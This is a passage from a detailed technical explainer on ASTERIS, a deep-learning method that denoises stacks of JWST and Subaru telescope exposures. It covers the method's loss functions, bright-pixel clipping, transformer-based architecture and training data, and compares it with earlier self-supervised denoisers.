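Finally, both sets of exposures must show the same scene. An asteroid may cross a pixel during one input exposure and be elsewhere during all the target exposures. The network learns to remove light that appears only once. This helps remove leftover cosmic rays but would also erase the asteroid. For a variable star, the network learns to predict the brightness at other times, so the output would probably lie between the measured brightness and the star's average. Small alignment errors blur the result, because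 averaging many slightly shifted images of a source makes it wider. The published tests of ASTERIS cover sources that neither move nor vary.

### Sixteen exposures and two losses

Guo and colleagues extend the Noise2Noise idea from pairs of images to pairs of image sets. Training requires at least 16 aligned exposures of a field, from which they draw an input set of eight and a target set of eight. Once trained, the network needs only eight exposures from the same instrument.

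Write X for the whole input set, Yᵢ for the i-th target exposure and fᵢ(X) for the i-th of the eight frames that the network returns. The average loss is the squared error between the averages of the two sets, summed over pixels:

L_avg = ‖ (1/8) Σ fᵢ(X) − (1/8) Σ Yᵢ ‖².

The frame loss is the absolute error of the individual frames, also summed over pixels and averaged over the eight:

L_frame = (1/8) Σ ‖ fᵢ(X) − Yᵢ ‖₁.

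The total loss is L = L_avg + k·L_frame, with k = 0.125. This report uses fᵢ(X) where the supplement has Xᵢ, which it calls the inputs. Taken literally, the supplement's version would compare two sets of raw exposures, so changing the network could not affect the loss. The caption to the paper's overview figure makes clear that both terms compare the network's output with the targets.

The average loss alone does little to constrain individual frames, because one frame could be too bright and another too dark as long as the errors cancelled. The frame loss therefore compares each frame with a real exposure.

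Guo and colleagues chose k to balance completeness, the fraction of true sources detected, against purity, the fraction of detections that are true. They trained further networks with k = 0 (average loss only), with k at 0.1 and 10 times the chosen value, and with the frame loss alone. They tested the networks on artificial sources and compared their F-scores, which combine completeness and purity. The F-score was similar for k between 0.1 and 10 times the chosen value, and higher than with either loss alone.

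A rough calculation suggests one reason why a hundredfold change in the weight k matters so little. In units of the noise in a single exposure, a perfect network on blank sky would still have an average loss of 1/8 = 0.125 per pixel, from the noise in the averaged target. Its frame loss would be 0.80, the mean absolute value of Gaussian noise, or 0.10 after multiplication by k. The two terms are therefore close in size, but errors increase them by different amounts. If all eight frames are wrong by the same small amount δ, the average loss grows by δ² and the weighted frame loss by only 0.05δ². Even at ten times the chosen k, the average loss would grow twice as much as the weighted frame loss. Over the whole range, then, the average loss mainly sets the brightness of the final image, and the frame loss constrains the individual frames.

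With the frame loss alone, the loss fell steeply twice during training and leveled off after each drop. Guo and colleagues interpret this as the network learning broad structure first and fine detail later.

### The mean, the median and a pixel that may hold a source

Guo and colleagues give a statistical reason for combining the two losses. Minimizing squared error gives the mean of the possible values, while minimizing absolute error gives their median, which is less sensitive to extreme values. They attribute higher completeness to the average loss and higher purity to the frame loss.

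The mean and median of a pixel's possible true values can be far apart. Suppose that 99 pixels in 100 are empty, the other holds a source of exactly 3σ, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If a pixel's measured value is 3σ, either it holds a source and the noise is zero, or it is empty and the noise is 3σ. Zero noise is e^4.5 ≈ 90 times as likely as noise of 3σ, but empty pixels are 99 times as common as pixels with a source. The odds of a source are therefore 90 to 99, a probability of 0.48, so the mean is about 1.4σ and the median is zero.

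The mean of the possible true values is 0.48 × 3σ ≈ 1.4σ. The median is 0, because the pixel is slightly more likely to be empty than not. An estimator that returns the mean favours completeness. It leaves a bump at every such pixel, so detection software with a low threshold would find all the real sources among them, but 52 per cent of its detections would be noise. Returning the median instead favours purity, because it leaves no bumps and so produces no false detections here, but the software would miss every real source.

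However, the median is 0 only if the targets are clean. Absolute error leads to the median of the targets, as Lehtinen and colleagues state, and the targets here are noisy exposures. Their values scatter around 0 in 52 per cent of cases and around 3σ in the other 48 per cent. If they scatter by σ, the median of the mixture is about 1.3σ, close to the mean of 1.43σ. If σ instead stands for the noise in the average of the eight inputs, a single target exposure scatters by 2.8σ and the median rises to 1.42σ. ASTERIS's two losses therefore lead to practically the same answer in this example.

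If the effect is real, the frame loss must therefore improve purity in some other way. An obvious possibility is that it reduces the influence of outliers. If 1 per cent of the target values contained a leftover cosmic ray of 50σ, the mean would rise by 0.5σ and the median by only 0.013σ, although ASTERIS removes values that bright before training. The constraint on individual frames may matter more. The tests with different k support using both losses but don't show which mechanism improves purity.

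Some independent evidence suggests that absolute error helps detection. Vaheb and colleagues used Noise2Noise to train the same network separately with absolute and squared error, and allowed at most 1 per cent of the detections to be false. They detected 62.9 per cent of the simulated objects with absolute error and 54.9 per cent with squared error. For a second network, the figures were 61.4 and 58.6 per cent. They attribute the advantage partly to bright pixels, which dominate a squared error. ASTERIS sets most of those pixels aside, so its gain from absolute error could be smaller.

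### How the answer depends on the typical sky

The example also depends on how common sources are, which the measurement does not show. The table changes only how common they are and keeps the measured value at 3σ. In the last column, the target noise is σ.

| Pixels that hold a source | Probability of a source, given 3σ | Mean | Median, clean targets | Median, noisy targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
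| 1 in 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.25σ | 0 | 0.11σ |
| 1 in 100 | 0.48 | 1.4σ | 0 | 1.3σ |
| 1 in 10 | 0.91 | 2.7σ | 3σ | 2.9σ |

Depending on background knowledge, the same measurement can yield an estimate anywhere from almost nothing to almost the full 3σ. Statisticians call this knowledge a prior. ASTERIS learns it from the training images, along with the usual shapes of sources and the usual texture of the noise. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the denoised image draws on both the eight exposures and "statistical priors" from the training data.

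A prior helps if the new field resembles the ones the network was trained on. In a richer field, the network may suppress real sources, and in an emptier one it may leave too many noise bumps. The prior has less influence here than in the example, because a real source covers several pixels in all eight exposures, and strong evidence overrides a prior. Its influence is greatest for sources near the detection limit, which are the ones ASTERIS is meant to add.

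Priors also affect the estimated brightness. In the 1-in-100 case, the mean estimate for pixels that hold a 3σ source averages about 1.5σ, half the true value. The missing light is spread as a tiny excess over the many empty pixels, so the estimate is still correct on average over the whole sky.

Chen, Eriksen and colleagues (2026), in *The PAU Survey*, found a loss of this kind in real data when they applied Noise2Void, which trains on single noisy images, to a survey that uses 40 narrow filters. The images looked cleaner, but the measured brightness of faint galaxies, between magnitudes 22 and 23, was typically far too low. Shrinkage towards the prior may not be the only cause, because they also found that the network returned negative values in noisy regions. Limiting those values brought the typical brightness back close to the original scale. Additional training on repeated exposures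 cut the random scatter of the measurements by 47 per cent in one filter while preserving that scale. Guo and colleagues report no systematic brightness bias for ASTERIS in their tests with artificial sources.

A learned prior could also make a network turn noise into sources. To check for this, *Deeper, Sharper, Faster* (2024) fed a galaxy-restoration network 10,000 noise-only images and found no invented sources. The artificial noise matched the mean and standard deviation of the noise in JWST images, which is not enough to reproduce the blotches that resampling creates.

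### Earlier denoisers

Noise2Noise needs two exposures of each scene, but several later methods train on one. Noise2Void (2019) hides a pixel and trains the network to predict its noisy value from the surrounding pixels. That value serves as the noisy target, so the Noise2Noise argument applies if the hidden pixel's noise is independent of its neighbours' noise. In resampled JWST images, the noise in neighbouring pixels is not independent, so the network can learn to reproduce part of it. Chen and colleagues found that even weak correlations caused artefacts in the background when they used a variant with an explicit noise model.

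Small sources are also difficult to handle. Vaheb and colleagues tested two relatives of Noise2Void on simulated images. Noise2Same failed to train. With Noise2Self, and at most 1 per cent false detections, they found 28 per cent of the objects, compared with 30 per cent in the untreated images. They suggest that a loss computed on a few hidden pixels gives little guidance for training when most pixels are nearly empty.

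Neighbor2Neighbor (2021), one of the two neural denoisers in the ASTERIS comparison, makes both the training input and the target from a single noisy image. It picks two adjacent pixels from each small block and puts one in the input and the other in the target, so each is half the size of the original. The method assumes that adjacent pixels receive nearly the same light but have independent noise. Neither assumption holds well in the F115W images, because the core of the PSF is only about one pixel wide, which makes brightness change sharply between adjacent pixels, and resampling correlates their noise.

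Another way to use a single image is to estimate the error mathematically. Stein's unbiased risk estimator (SURE) compares the output with the noisy input and adds a penalty for each output pixel that follows its own input too closely. It requires the noise level. In the simulations of Vaheb and colleagues, SURE led to the detection of 57 per cent of the objects at the same limit on false detections, about as many as Noise2Noise with squared error.

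Zhang, Nord and colleagues (2022), in *Noise2Astro*, applied Noise2Noise to simulated pairs of images showing the same galaxy with different noise. For broad, smooth galaxies, the network recovered 98 per cent of the light with Poisson noise and 96 per cent with Gaussian noise. In an experiment with more compact galaxies, its output was wrong where the light was sharply peaked. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method suits faint, diffuse objects and needs training images that resemble the target. ASTERIS was tested mainly on point sources, which are compact rather than diffuse.

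*Astronomical image denoising by self-supervised deep learning and restoration processes* (Liu et al., 2025, *Nature Astronomy*) presents a single-image method that combines a neural network with further restoration steps. The method made weak galaxy structures much clearer in Hubble images. Vaheb and colleagues object that such methods replace abnormal pixels using arbitrary thresholds, which could discard faint sources near the noise limit. Clearer images don't rule this out, because a viewer can't see from the image that a source is missing.

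The closest forerunner of ASTERIS is DeepCAD, a microscopy method that the same Tsinghua laboratory published in 2021. Its first author, Xinyang Li, is also an author of the ASTERIS paper. DeepCAD removes noise from videos of active neurons by splitting each video into odd and even frames and using one series as the input and the other as the target. This works because the video is fast enough that neighbouring frames show almost the same activity. Other microscopists have returned to single images. *Self-inspired learning for denoising live-cell super-resolution microscopy* describes SN2N, which applies the Noise2Noise idea to a single noisy frame.

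| Method | What it trains on | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise2Void | Single noisy images | Noise independent between neighbouring pixels |
| Neighbor2Neighbor | Single noisy images | The same, and nearly equal light in adjacent pixels |
| SURE | Single noisy images and the noise strength | A correct noise model |
| Noise2Noise | Two exposures of each scene | Noise independent between the exposures, with mean zero |
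| DeepCAD | Video, split into odd and even frames | The same, and little change between frames |
| ASTERIS | Two sets of eight exposures | Noise independent between the sets, with mean zero, and an unchanging sky |

Like DeepCAD, ASTERIS learns from many frames at once. It adds the two-part loss, the separate treatment of bright pixels and a network that works on unordered exposures instead of a video. Guo and colleagues criticize earlier work for relying on the overall S/N of an image, which can improve while real sources disappear. They judge ASTERIS by completeness and purity instead.

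The drawback is that the method needs more data. Vaheb and colleagues object that many observations do not provide several exposures of one field, and that a network as large as ASTERIS takes a lot of computing power to run. Deep JWST surveys take many exposures anyway, so only the second objection applies to them.

In the published comparison, ASTERIS gained about 0.9 magnitudes more than Noise2Noise at 90 per cent completeness. Guo and colleagues ran Noise2Noise both on the finished stack of eight exposures and on each exposure before averaging. In neither case could the network compare the exposures with one another, as ASTERIS does. But the two methods also use different loss functions, so comparing exposures may not account for the whole difference.

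## Subtracting the background and setting bright pixels aside

Before running ASTERIS, Guo and colleagues turn each exposure into a calibrated, aligned image and remove the steady glow of the sky with conventional software. They then split the pixel values by brightness and give the network only the faint ones.

### From raw readings to aligned images

Version 1.15.1 of the standard pipeline processes the JWST data. Its first stage fits a line through each pixel's readings and is set to flag any jump above 3σ as a cosmic ray. If the noise is Gaussian, about one in 370 steps between readings will exceed that threshold without a cosmic ray, so the pipeline discards a little good data to catch weaker cosmic rays.

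Guo and colleagues run the second stage with default settings. It corrects for differences in sensitivity between pixels and converts the slopes to physical units. They then subtract the 1/f stripes, reduce scattered light in the short-wavelength detectors and estimate the background. These extra steps follow published work by JWST's commissioning team and by CEERS, an early JWST galaxy survey.

The researchers align the exposures by matching the sources in each one to a catalogue of known positions. For the JADES Origins Field (JOF), where they later searched for distant galaxies, the catalogue comes from JWST's own images. For the other fields, it comes from the DESI Legacy Imaging Survey, which used ground-based telescopes. ASTERIS depends mainly on how well the exposures are aligned with one another, since a shift common to all eight does no harm. A half-pixel error (0.02 arcseconds)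 in one exposure is more than half the width of the PSF's core in F115W.

Guo and colleagues inspected the JOF exposures by eye and excluded 27 with artefacts, about 6 per cent of the total, from seven of the field's 14 filters. ASTERIS has therefore not been shown to handle such artefacts, and anyone who applies it to a new field would need to make a similar inspection. Finally, the pipeline resamples the remaining exposures onto the common grid.

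The Subaru images need a more elaborate sky subtraction because the sky is much brighter and changes faster. Guo and colleagues process them with MCSRED, a software package for the telescope's infrared camera. The first run corrects the sensitivity differences and optical distortion, and subtracts a preliminary sky image based on medians. This sky image can still contain some light from stars and galaxies, so subtracting it can make them too faint. The team therefore uses the first result to locate these sources, masks them, and runs the package again. The second run also fits a smooth polynomial surface to the remaining sky and subtracts it.

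### What subtraction leaves behind

These steps remove most of the steady light from the sky and, at Subaru, from the warm telescope, but they don't remove the random scatter in that light. In the earlier example of a 14-minute JWST exposure, the scatter of 42 electrons remains after subtraction. The lower estimate for the heat at Subaru is a background 30 times as bright, which would leave 5.5 times as much scatter if all else were equal.

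The background estimate is never perfect, so a small offset can remain and vary across the image. The network would learn to reproduce this offset during training. An offset of 0.3 times the noise in a single exposure, if shared by all eight exposures, is 0.85 times the noise in their average.

Guo and colleagues therefore subtract the median from each pair of input and target sets, which covers a patch of sky 128 pixels (about 5 arcseconds) wide. Subtracting one value per patch removes offsets and most of any gradient much wider than the patch, but it leaves stripes, blotches and scattered light on smaller scales. These remain in the data given to the network, along with the random noise and the faint sources.

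The supplement describes this local subtraction only for training. When the trained network runs on new images, it processes patches of up to 800 pixels (32 arcseconds), and the normalization described below subtracts a single median computed across the images. A slow gradient could therefore remain in the input, although the training data contained few such gradients. How much this matters probably depends on how well the earlier background subtraction worked.

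### The data cube and the 3σ split

The aligned exposures form a data cube, with two dimensions for position on the sky and one for the exposure number. Guo and colleagues call this third dimension temporal, but the exposures need not be evenly spaced in time.

ASTERIS computes σ from the pixel values in all the exposures, then splits the cube at 3σ above the background. The faint part, below this threshold, goes to the network, while the bright part bypasses it. The manuscript's methods summary mistakenly states that training used only the bright part. The journal version, Guo (2026), corrects this error.

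σ has to describe the noise and not the sources. If one pixel in 1,000 had a brightness of 100σ, the plain standard deviation of all the pixels would be 3.3 times too large, and the threshold would be far too high. Clipping programs usually avoid this by discarding the outliers, recomputing σ and repeating until it settles.

The threshold applies to single exposures, so it is less strict than it sounds. A pixel 3σ above the background in each of eight exposures reaches 3√8 ≈ 8.5 times the noise in their average. Ordinary stacking already detects such a pixel easily, so denoising it would reveal nothing new. Most of the sources ASTERIS is meant to add are well below the threshold in every exposure.

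Before the faint part enters the network, each value X is normalized to

Z = (X − μ)/σ,

where μ is the median and σ the standard deviation across the images. A Z of 1 then means one standard deviation above the background, whatever the filter or exposure time. This common scale is one reason why a single network can handle many filters and observing programmes. After denoising, the program reverses the step with X = σZ + μ.

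The program takes the median of the bright part across the exposures, which removes leftover cosmic rays. It then puts the bright part back into the denoised image.

### One faint pixel and one bright pixel

Suppose the sky contributes 200 units to every pixel and the background subtraction removes 199, leaving a median of μ = 1. If σ = 10, the threshold is 1 + 3 × 10 = 31. The table follows a pixel with a true signal of 8 units at the edge of a faint galaxy and a pixel with a true signal of 120 units in a star. All the numbers are invented, including the network's output.

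| Step | Faint pixel | Bright pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Eight values after background subtraction | 14, −3, 22, 9, 1, 17, −6, 18 | 118, 131, 109, 125, 640, 122, 114, 128 |
| Position relative to 31 | All below | All above |
| Normalized values | 1.3, −0.4, 2.1, 0.8, 0, 1.6, −0.7, 1.7 | None |
| Processing | The network returns eight values with a mean of 0.7 | Median of the eight values |
| Value in the final image | 0.7 × 10 + 1 = 8 | 123.5 |
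| Plain average, for comparison | 9 | 186 |

In the faint pixel, the plain average happens to equal the true signal plus the remaining background. Its uncertainty is 10/√8 = 3.5 units, so the signal is only 2.3 times the noise. The network can reduce this uncertainty by also using neighbouring pixels, but that risks pulling the value towards what is typical for the sky.

In the bright pixel, a cosmic ray that the earlier steps missed in one exposure raises the plain average to 186 but hardly affects the median. Without a cosmic ray, the median of eight Gaussian values is about 16 per cent noisier than the mean. Bright sources in an ASTERIS image are therefore as noisy as in an ordinary stack, or possibly a little noisier.

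The noise in the final image is therefore uneven. Astronomers usually estimate uncertainty from the scatter on empty sky. The network has reduced that scatter, so the estimate would be too small for a bright star. ASTERIS also doesn't help with a faint source in front of a bright galaxy if their combined light exceeds 3σ in each exposure, because those pixels never enter the network.

### The "screening mechanism" in the press

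Press accounts attribute much of the method's success to a "photometric adaptive screening mechanism". According to Tsinghua University, it distinguishes subtle noise fluctuations from real signals, and Xinhua gives a similar description. ARY News' *New Chinese AI model captures deepest ever views of the universe* (2026) says that it separates "very subtle light signals". Deng quotes a team member who calls the mechanism the core of ASTERIS. In that account, it models noise fluctuations and source brightness together and guides the network toward faint signals.

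Guo and colleagues don't use this name for any component. The closest match is the 3σ split, because it selects pixels by their brightness relative to the measured noise. They also justify it in similar terms, writing that the threshold "concentrates the neural network's learning capacity" on the parts of the image with low S/N. Another candidate is a network block that reweights features, but "photometric" fits a brightness threshold better.

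If the phrase does refer to the split, the press accounts overstate what the split does. A threshold cannot distinguish a faint galaxy from a noise bump of the same height, because both fall below 3σ and enter the network together. Any separation happens later, in the network. The team member's remark about modelling noise and brightness together also fits the trained network better than a threshold.

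### Other ways to handle bright pixels

Guo and colleagues trained additional versions of ASTERIS to test whether the split was necessary, and compared the versions on a crowded F115W field and on artificial sources.

Without clipping, both completeness and purity became much worse, probably because the training loss includes squared error. If the network's prediction for a star's pixel of 1,000σ is off by 1 per cent, the error is 10σ and the squared error is 100σ², the same as the total from 100 empty pixels that are each off by 1σ. Training would therefore mostly reduce errors in a few bright pixels that need no denoising.

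A different loss function can reduce the influence of bright pixels without removing them. Guo and colleagues tried a Poisson loss in place of the squared error. For a predicted count ĝ and a target count g, it is

L = ĝ − g log(ĝ + ε) + log(g!),

where ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. Near the best prediction, the slope of this loss is about (ĝ − g)/ĝ. The slope determines how strongly an error changes the network's settings, so the same error has a hundred times less influence in a pixel that is a hundred times brighter.

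Using a Poisson loss and weighting the original losses by flux each improved on the unclipped version by a similar amount, but clipping at 3σ gave better completeness and purity than either. One possible reason is that the Poisson formula applies to counts, which are never negative, whereas about half the values on empty sky are negative after background subtraction. The bright pixels also remain in the input, so the network must still use some of its capacity to represent them.

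The choice of threshold mattered most when it was too low. Clipping at 2σ left more outliers in the denoised images. Guo and colleagues attribute this mainly to bright regions, where many pixels are clipped and bypass the network. Even on empty sky, Gaussian noise alone has a 17 per cent chance of pushing at least one of a pixel's eight values above a 2σ threshold, compared with 1 per cent at 3σ.

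Clipping at 5σ gave slightly lower purity than clipping at 3σ. The higher threshold lets more light from bright sources into the network, along with any leftover cosmic rays between 3σ and 5σ. The small difference suggests that the threshold is not critical in this range, and Guo and colleagues say only that they chose 3σ "for practical reasons". They made the comparison in one filter and one field, so a different value could work better for another camera.

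### Sources near the threshold

The clipping acts on each value separately, so noise can push the same pixel above the threshold in some exposures and leave it below in others. Out of eight exposures, a pixel with a true brightness of 2σ exceeds the 3σ threshold in one or two on average, a 3σ pixel in four, and a 4σ pixel in six or seven.

The effect on the measured brightness depends on how the program handles the clipped values, which Guo and colleagues do not specify. Replacing them with 3σ would lower the 2σ pixel's average only slightly, as noted earlier. If the program ignores them, the average falls to 1.71σ. If it replaces them with the background level, the average falls to 1.44σ, which would make the pixel 0.36 magnitudes too faint.

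The bright part may not restore the missing light correctly. If its median includes all eight exposures, one or two high values have little effect. If it includes only the clipped values, the result must lie above 3σ and is too bright. Either error could produce a step in brightness around every star and galaxy, where the light drops below the threshold.

Guo and colleagues looked for such steps by plotting the brightness along lines through real images. One pair of plots shows the bright and faint parts of a JWST image in the F150W filter separately. Three more compare ASTERIS with an ordinary stack of F115W exposures from a programme not used for training. The researchers report no discontinuity. The plots should reveal a large step, but a few lines through noisy images can't rule out an average error of a few tenths of σ.

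The tests with artificial sources provide better evidence. Some pixels in the artificial sources of magnitude 30 and brighter exceeded the threshold, so these sources passed partly through the network and partly around it. Guo and colleagues found no systematic error in the measured brightness of these sources. Fainter artificial sources stayed below the threshold apart from occasional noise peaks, so the split should have little effect on sources near the detection limit.

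However, the injected sources were point sources, which have only a few pixels near the threshold. A large galaxy has a ring of such pixels where its bright centre fades into the outskirts. An error there would distort the galaxy's profile even if the brightness of point sources were correct. Injecting artificial galaxies of known shape and comparing their profiles before and after denoising would test this.

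## The network that reads eight exposures together

After the 3σ split and normalization, the faint values go into a neural network. During training, each input is a cube of 8 × 128 × 128 values, which holds eight exposures of a patch of sky about 5 arcseconds wide. The network returns a cube of the same size and averages its eight frames into one image. Guo and colleagues built the network by combining the U-Net, which processes an image at several resolutions, with Restormer, a 2022 transformer for removing blur, rain and noise from photographs.

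### Convolutions and the U-Net

The basic operation is a three-dimensional convolution, which replaces each value in the cube with a weighted sum of 27 values from three rows, three columns and three consecutive exposures. Training sets the weights, which are the same at every position, so a faint star produces the same response wherever it lies in the patch.

Each set of weights turns the cube into a filtered copy called a channel, and the network computes many channels side by side. One might respond to compact bumps, another to horizontal edges, and a third to values that are high in one exposure but ordinary in the next. Nonlinear steps between the convolutions are essential because a chain of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, and no fixed weighted sum can remove a cosmic ray in one exposure while keeping a star that appears in all eight.

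Each convolution extends the area that influences an output pixel by only one pixel in every direction, so it would take 64 convolutions for the edge of a 128-pixel patch to affect its centre. This reach is too short to capture stripes or scattered light, which extend over many pixels.

A U-Net shrinks the image so that each convolution covers more of the original. Its first half, the encoder, alternates processing with downsampling, which lowers the resolution and increases the number of channels. Its second half, the decoder, reverses these steps. *Efficient Transformer for High Resolution Image Motion Deblurring* (2025) describes Restormer as having four resolution levels, the coarsest with an eighth of the original width and height and eight times as many channels. If ASTERIS shrinks its patches as much, the coarsest level is 16 pixels wide, and one convolution there spans 24 original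 pixels, or about 1 arcsecond. At that level the network can estimate a smooth background error from hundreds of original pixels.

Downsampling alone would ruin point sources, because the core of the PSF in F115W is only about one pixel wide. The U-Net therefore has skip connections, which copy features from each encoder level directly to the decoder level of the same size. The decoder can then combine a broad estimate of the background with the original fine detail. The copied detail includes pixel-scale noise, so the later layers still have to separate that noise from the sources.

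### Attention across channels

An attention step computes its weights from the data, whereas a convolution applies the same weights to every image after training. Most transformers compute one weight for every pair of positions, which is impractical here. A training cube has N = 131,072 positions, so there would be N² ≈ 17 billion weights. At two bytes each, they would take up 34 gigabytes for one step on one cube, which is most of the memory on one of the 40-gigabyte graphics processors (GPUs) used for training.

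Restormer compares channels instead of positions. It computes three tables from the features, called queries (Q), keys (K) and values (V), each with one row per channel and one column per position. After scaling the rows of Q and K to equal length, it calculates

A = softmax(QKᵀ/α) and output = AV,

where training sets the number α. Each entry of QKᵀ multiplies a query row by a key row, position by position, and adds up the products over the whole cube. It is large when the two patterns are strong in the same places. The softmax function turns each row of the result into positive weights that add up to 1.

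Suppose there are three channels and α is 0.5, and the first channel's query has similarities of 1, 0.5 and 0 with the three keys. The softmax then gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At every position in the cube, the new first channel is 0.67 times the first row of V plus 0.24 times the second plus 0.09 times the third.

With C channels, the table A has C² entries, or 2,304 if C is 48. The number of multiplications falls from about N²C to about NC², a factor of N/C ≈ 2,700. This reduction is greater for larger images. The channel table stays the same size, whereas a table of all pairs of positions would have 26 trillion entries for the patches of 800 × 800 pixels that ASTERIS processes after training.

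This saving also limits the step. Since A applies the same weights everywhere, it cannot link one pixel to another particular pixel, but it gives every pixel access to a summary of the whole patch. In a patch with strong stripes, the channels that respond to stripes would have different similarities to other channels than in a clean patch, and the network could mix them differently. A local artefact has less influence on the summary of a larger patch, and an 800-pixel patch covers 39 times the area of a training patch.

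Guo and colleagues extend this block from flat images to cubes. They write out its name as "multi-deconvolved-head-transposed-attention", which could mislead astronomers, for whom deconvolution means removing the telescope's blur. In the original name, from Restormer, "Dconv" stands for depth-wise convolution, which filters each channel separately before the comparison. The "heads" are groups of channels with separate tables, and "transposed" refers to comparing rows instead of columns.

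### Gates and the final average

A gated feed-forward block follows each attention block. It computes two versions of each feature, a and b, and multiplies them as GELU(a) × b. GELU(a) is a times the fraction of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of a. When a is 2, the block multiplies b by 1.95, and when a is −2, it multiplies b by −0.05, which almost removes it. A channel that responds to a peak in only one exposure could therefore suppress the features that would preserve that peak. The encoder and decoder repeat their blocks four, six or eight times, depending on the level.

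Guo and colleagues chose the gate because the sky is much brighter than the faint sources and the later layers need the most informative features. The average sky has already been removed at this point, so the gate can help only with the remaining scatter and structure.

Near the output, another attention block combines features from different positions and exposures. The network then produces its eight frames and averages them. Most of the noise reduction should happen before this averaging. The target exposures are selected at random, so the best prediction is the same for all eight. A perfectly trained network would therefore return eight identical frames, and averaging them would change nothing. In a real network, averaging removes the small differences that remain between the frames.

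The network's parts seem to address different kinds of structured noise, with convolutions handling blotches a few pixels wide, coarse levels handling smooth gradients, and channel attention handling patterns that extend across the patch. Comparing exposures helps with all of them, because a stripe or blotch usually changes from one exposure to the next while a galaxy does not. This explanation rests on the reasoning behind the design rather than on measurements. Guo and colleagues tested different loss functions and clipping thresholds but report no versions without the attention blocks, gates or skip connections.

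The Noise2Noise baseline used for comparison also has Restormer's design, but its gain was much smaller, so channel attention alone cannot explain ASTERIS's advantage.

### Exposure number in place of time

"Spatiotemporal" in the paper's title means position on the sky plus exposure number. The input contains no dates or times, so the network cannot distinguish exposures taken an hour apart from exposures taken a month apart. It therefore cannot follow a background that drifts steadily or a star that brightens.

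The order of the exposures should not matter, but the convolutions do not guarantee this. They combine the third exposure directly with the second and fourth, but combine the first with the eighth only in later layers, so changing the order changes the calculation. Training discourages the network from relying on order because the exposures are drawn at random, which leaves nothing useful to learn from their sequence.

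Guo and colleagues tested whether the order of the exposures affects the output by running the same eight in five other orders, out of 40,320 possible ones. Completeness, purity and F-score hardly changed, and the numbers of true and false detections were almost identical at every magnitude. They also compared two orders on real F090W images of a randomly chosen field and a crowded one, and concluded that reordering has little effect on the output.

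Getting the same number of detections from different exposure orders does not prove that the same faint sources appear each time, since one borderline detection could replace another. An astronomer who doubts a source could run the exposures through the network in several orders and see whether it persists. This would reveal errors that depend on the order, but not a chance peak in the data.

### Training

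Guo and colleagues trained two networks for JWST, one for filters centred below 2.5 μm and one for longer wavelengths, because NIRCam uses different detectors for the two ranges. They cut the exposures into 120,000 cubes, which form 60,000 pairs of input and target. The sky in the training data is less varied than the number of pairs suggests, because the pairs must show the same galaxies repeatedly, through different filters or in overlapping patches. Without overlap, 60,000 patches would cover about 440 square arcminutes, 48 times the area of the JOF, but the data come from only three fields.

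The program varies the training data in two ways. Before each epoch (one pass through the data), it draws a new random set of input exposures for every patch. Even a field with the minimum of 16 exposures has 12,870 possible sets of eight inputs. The program also rotates and flips the cubes at random. Rotation by 90 degrees turns horizontal stripes into vertical ones, so the network cannot learn that stripes run in only one direction. This loses a little information about the detector but lets the network work at any orientation.

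Training updates the network's parameters after each batch of 12 pairs, or 5,000 times per epoch. Both networks converged within 10 epochs, which took about 26 hours per network on four Nvidia A100 GPUs, or roughly 200 GPU-hours in total.

Running the trained network takes much less computation than training it. On the same four processors, ASTERIS takes 18.1 seconds to process eight exposures of 1,650 × 1,650 pixels. Each exposure covers an area 66 arcseconds wide, slightly larger than the field of view of one short-wavelength detector. The JOF images contain about 20 million pixels per filter, so denoising all 14 filters at the same speed would take about half an hour.

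The training exposures differ in length. Dividing total time by number of exposures gives about 730 seconds for the shortest in the GLIMPSE programme and 2,750 seconds for those in the JOF. Normalization lets one network process them all. Guo and colleagues also applied the network to exposures of about 510 seconds from a programme outside the training data and found it generally applicable there.

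### Which data trained and tested the network

NIRCam has two halves, A and B. Each has four short-wavelength detectors, numbered 1 to 4, and one long-wavelength detector, numbered 5. The supplement lists which detectors supplied data for training and for testing:

| Programme | Filters | Detectors for training | Detectors for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIMPSE (3293) | F115W | A1, A2, A4, B1, B4 | A3, B2, B3 |
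| | F090W | A2–A4, B1–B4 | A1 |
| | F444W | B5 | A5 |
| | Six others | All | None |
| JOF (1210 and 3215) | 12 of the field's 14 | All | None |
| JEMS (1963) | F182M, F210M | All | None |
| Mega Science (4111) | 13 | None | All |

In the journal version, Guo writes that the network for the tests with artificial sources learned from "four other observing programs". The word "other" is wrong, because GLIMPSE, which supplied the test images, is also one of the four training programmes. GLIMPSE appears by its number, 3293, in the manuscript's list of training programmes, which misprints the two JOF programmes as 1215 and 3210.

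As Guo states, the test exposures were not in the training data. Within GLIMPSE, the test and training exposures differ in their combination of detector and filter. For example, the artificial sources were added to GLIMPSE's F115W images from detector A3, and the network had trained on GLIMPSE's F115W images only from other detectors. But it had also trained on GLIMPSE images from A3 in F090W, F150W and F200W, and on F115W images of the JOF from all eight short-wavelength detectors, including A3.

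This overlap should matter little for the artificial sources, because they were not in any training image and the random noise in the test exposures is independent of the noise in the training exposures. But the test conditions are favourable, since the training and test images share a programme, filter and exposure time, and have very similar backgrounds and processing. The gain might be smaller for a programme with different backgrounds or dithers.

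Tests on real galaxies are slightly less independent of the training data, because GLIMPSE observed a single field and the same galaxies appear in the training images through other filters. A network that memorized their positions would score better on these tests than it should. Mega Science, a survey of another galaxy cluster, avoids this problem because none of its data was used in training. Guo and colleagues also separated the Subaru network's training and test data by date, training it on images from 2017 and 2024 and testing it on images from February 2025.

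### Reusing the JOF exposures

The table lists the JOF exposures only as training data. Guo and colleagues later used ASTERIS to denoise the same field and search it for distant galaxies, so the network did process exposures it had trained on. This does not contradict their statement about test data, because they treat the search as an application, not a test.

In many uses of machine learning, testing a network on its training data would invalidate the result. A network that learns to classify galaxies from labelled examples can memorize the labels, and its score on those examples is then a poor guide to its performance on new ones. ASTERIS had no labels to memorize, and its training included neither a list of galaxies nor a clean image of the JOF. Many self-supervised denoisers train on the same images they clean, which can help because the network learns the noise and the typical sources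 of that field.

The network could memorize noise. If it could recognize a patch, it would minimize its loss by reproducing the average of the possible target exposures, including the noise left in that average. A chance peak in the deep image could then survive denoising and look like a faint galaxy. Memorization is more plausible for a filter with 18 exposures than for one with 168, because fewer exposures leave more noise in the average and give the network fewer combinations.

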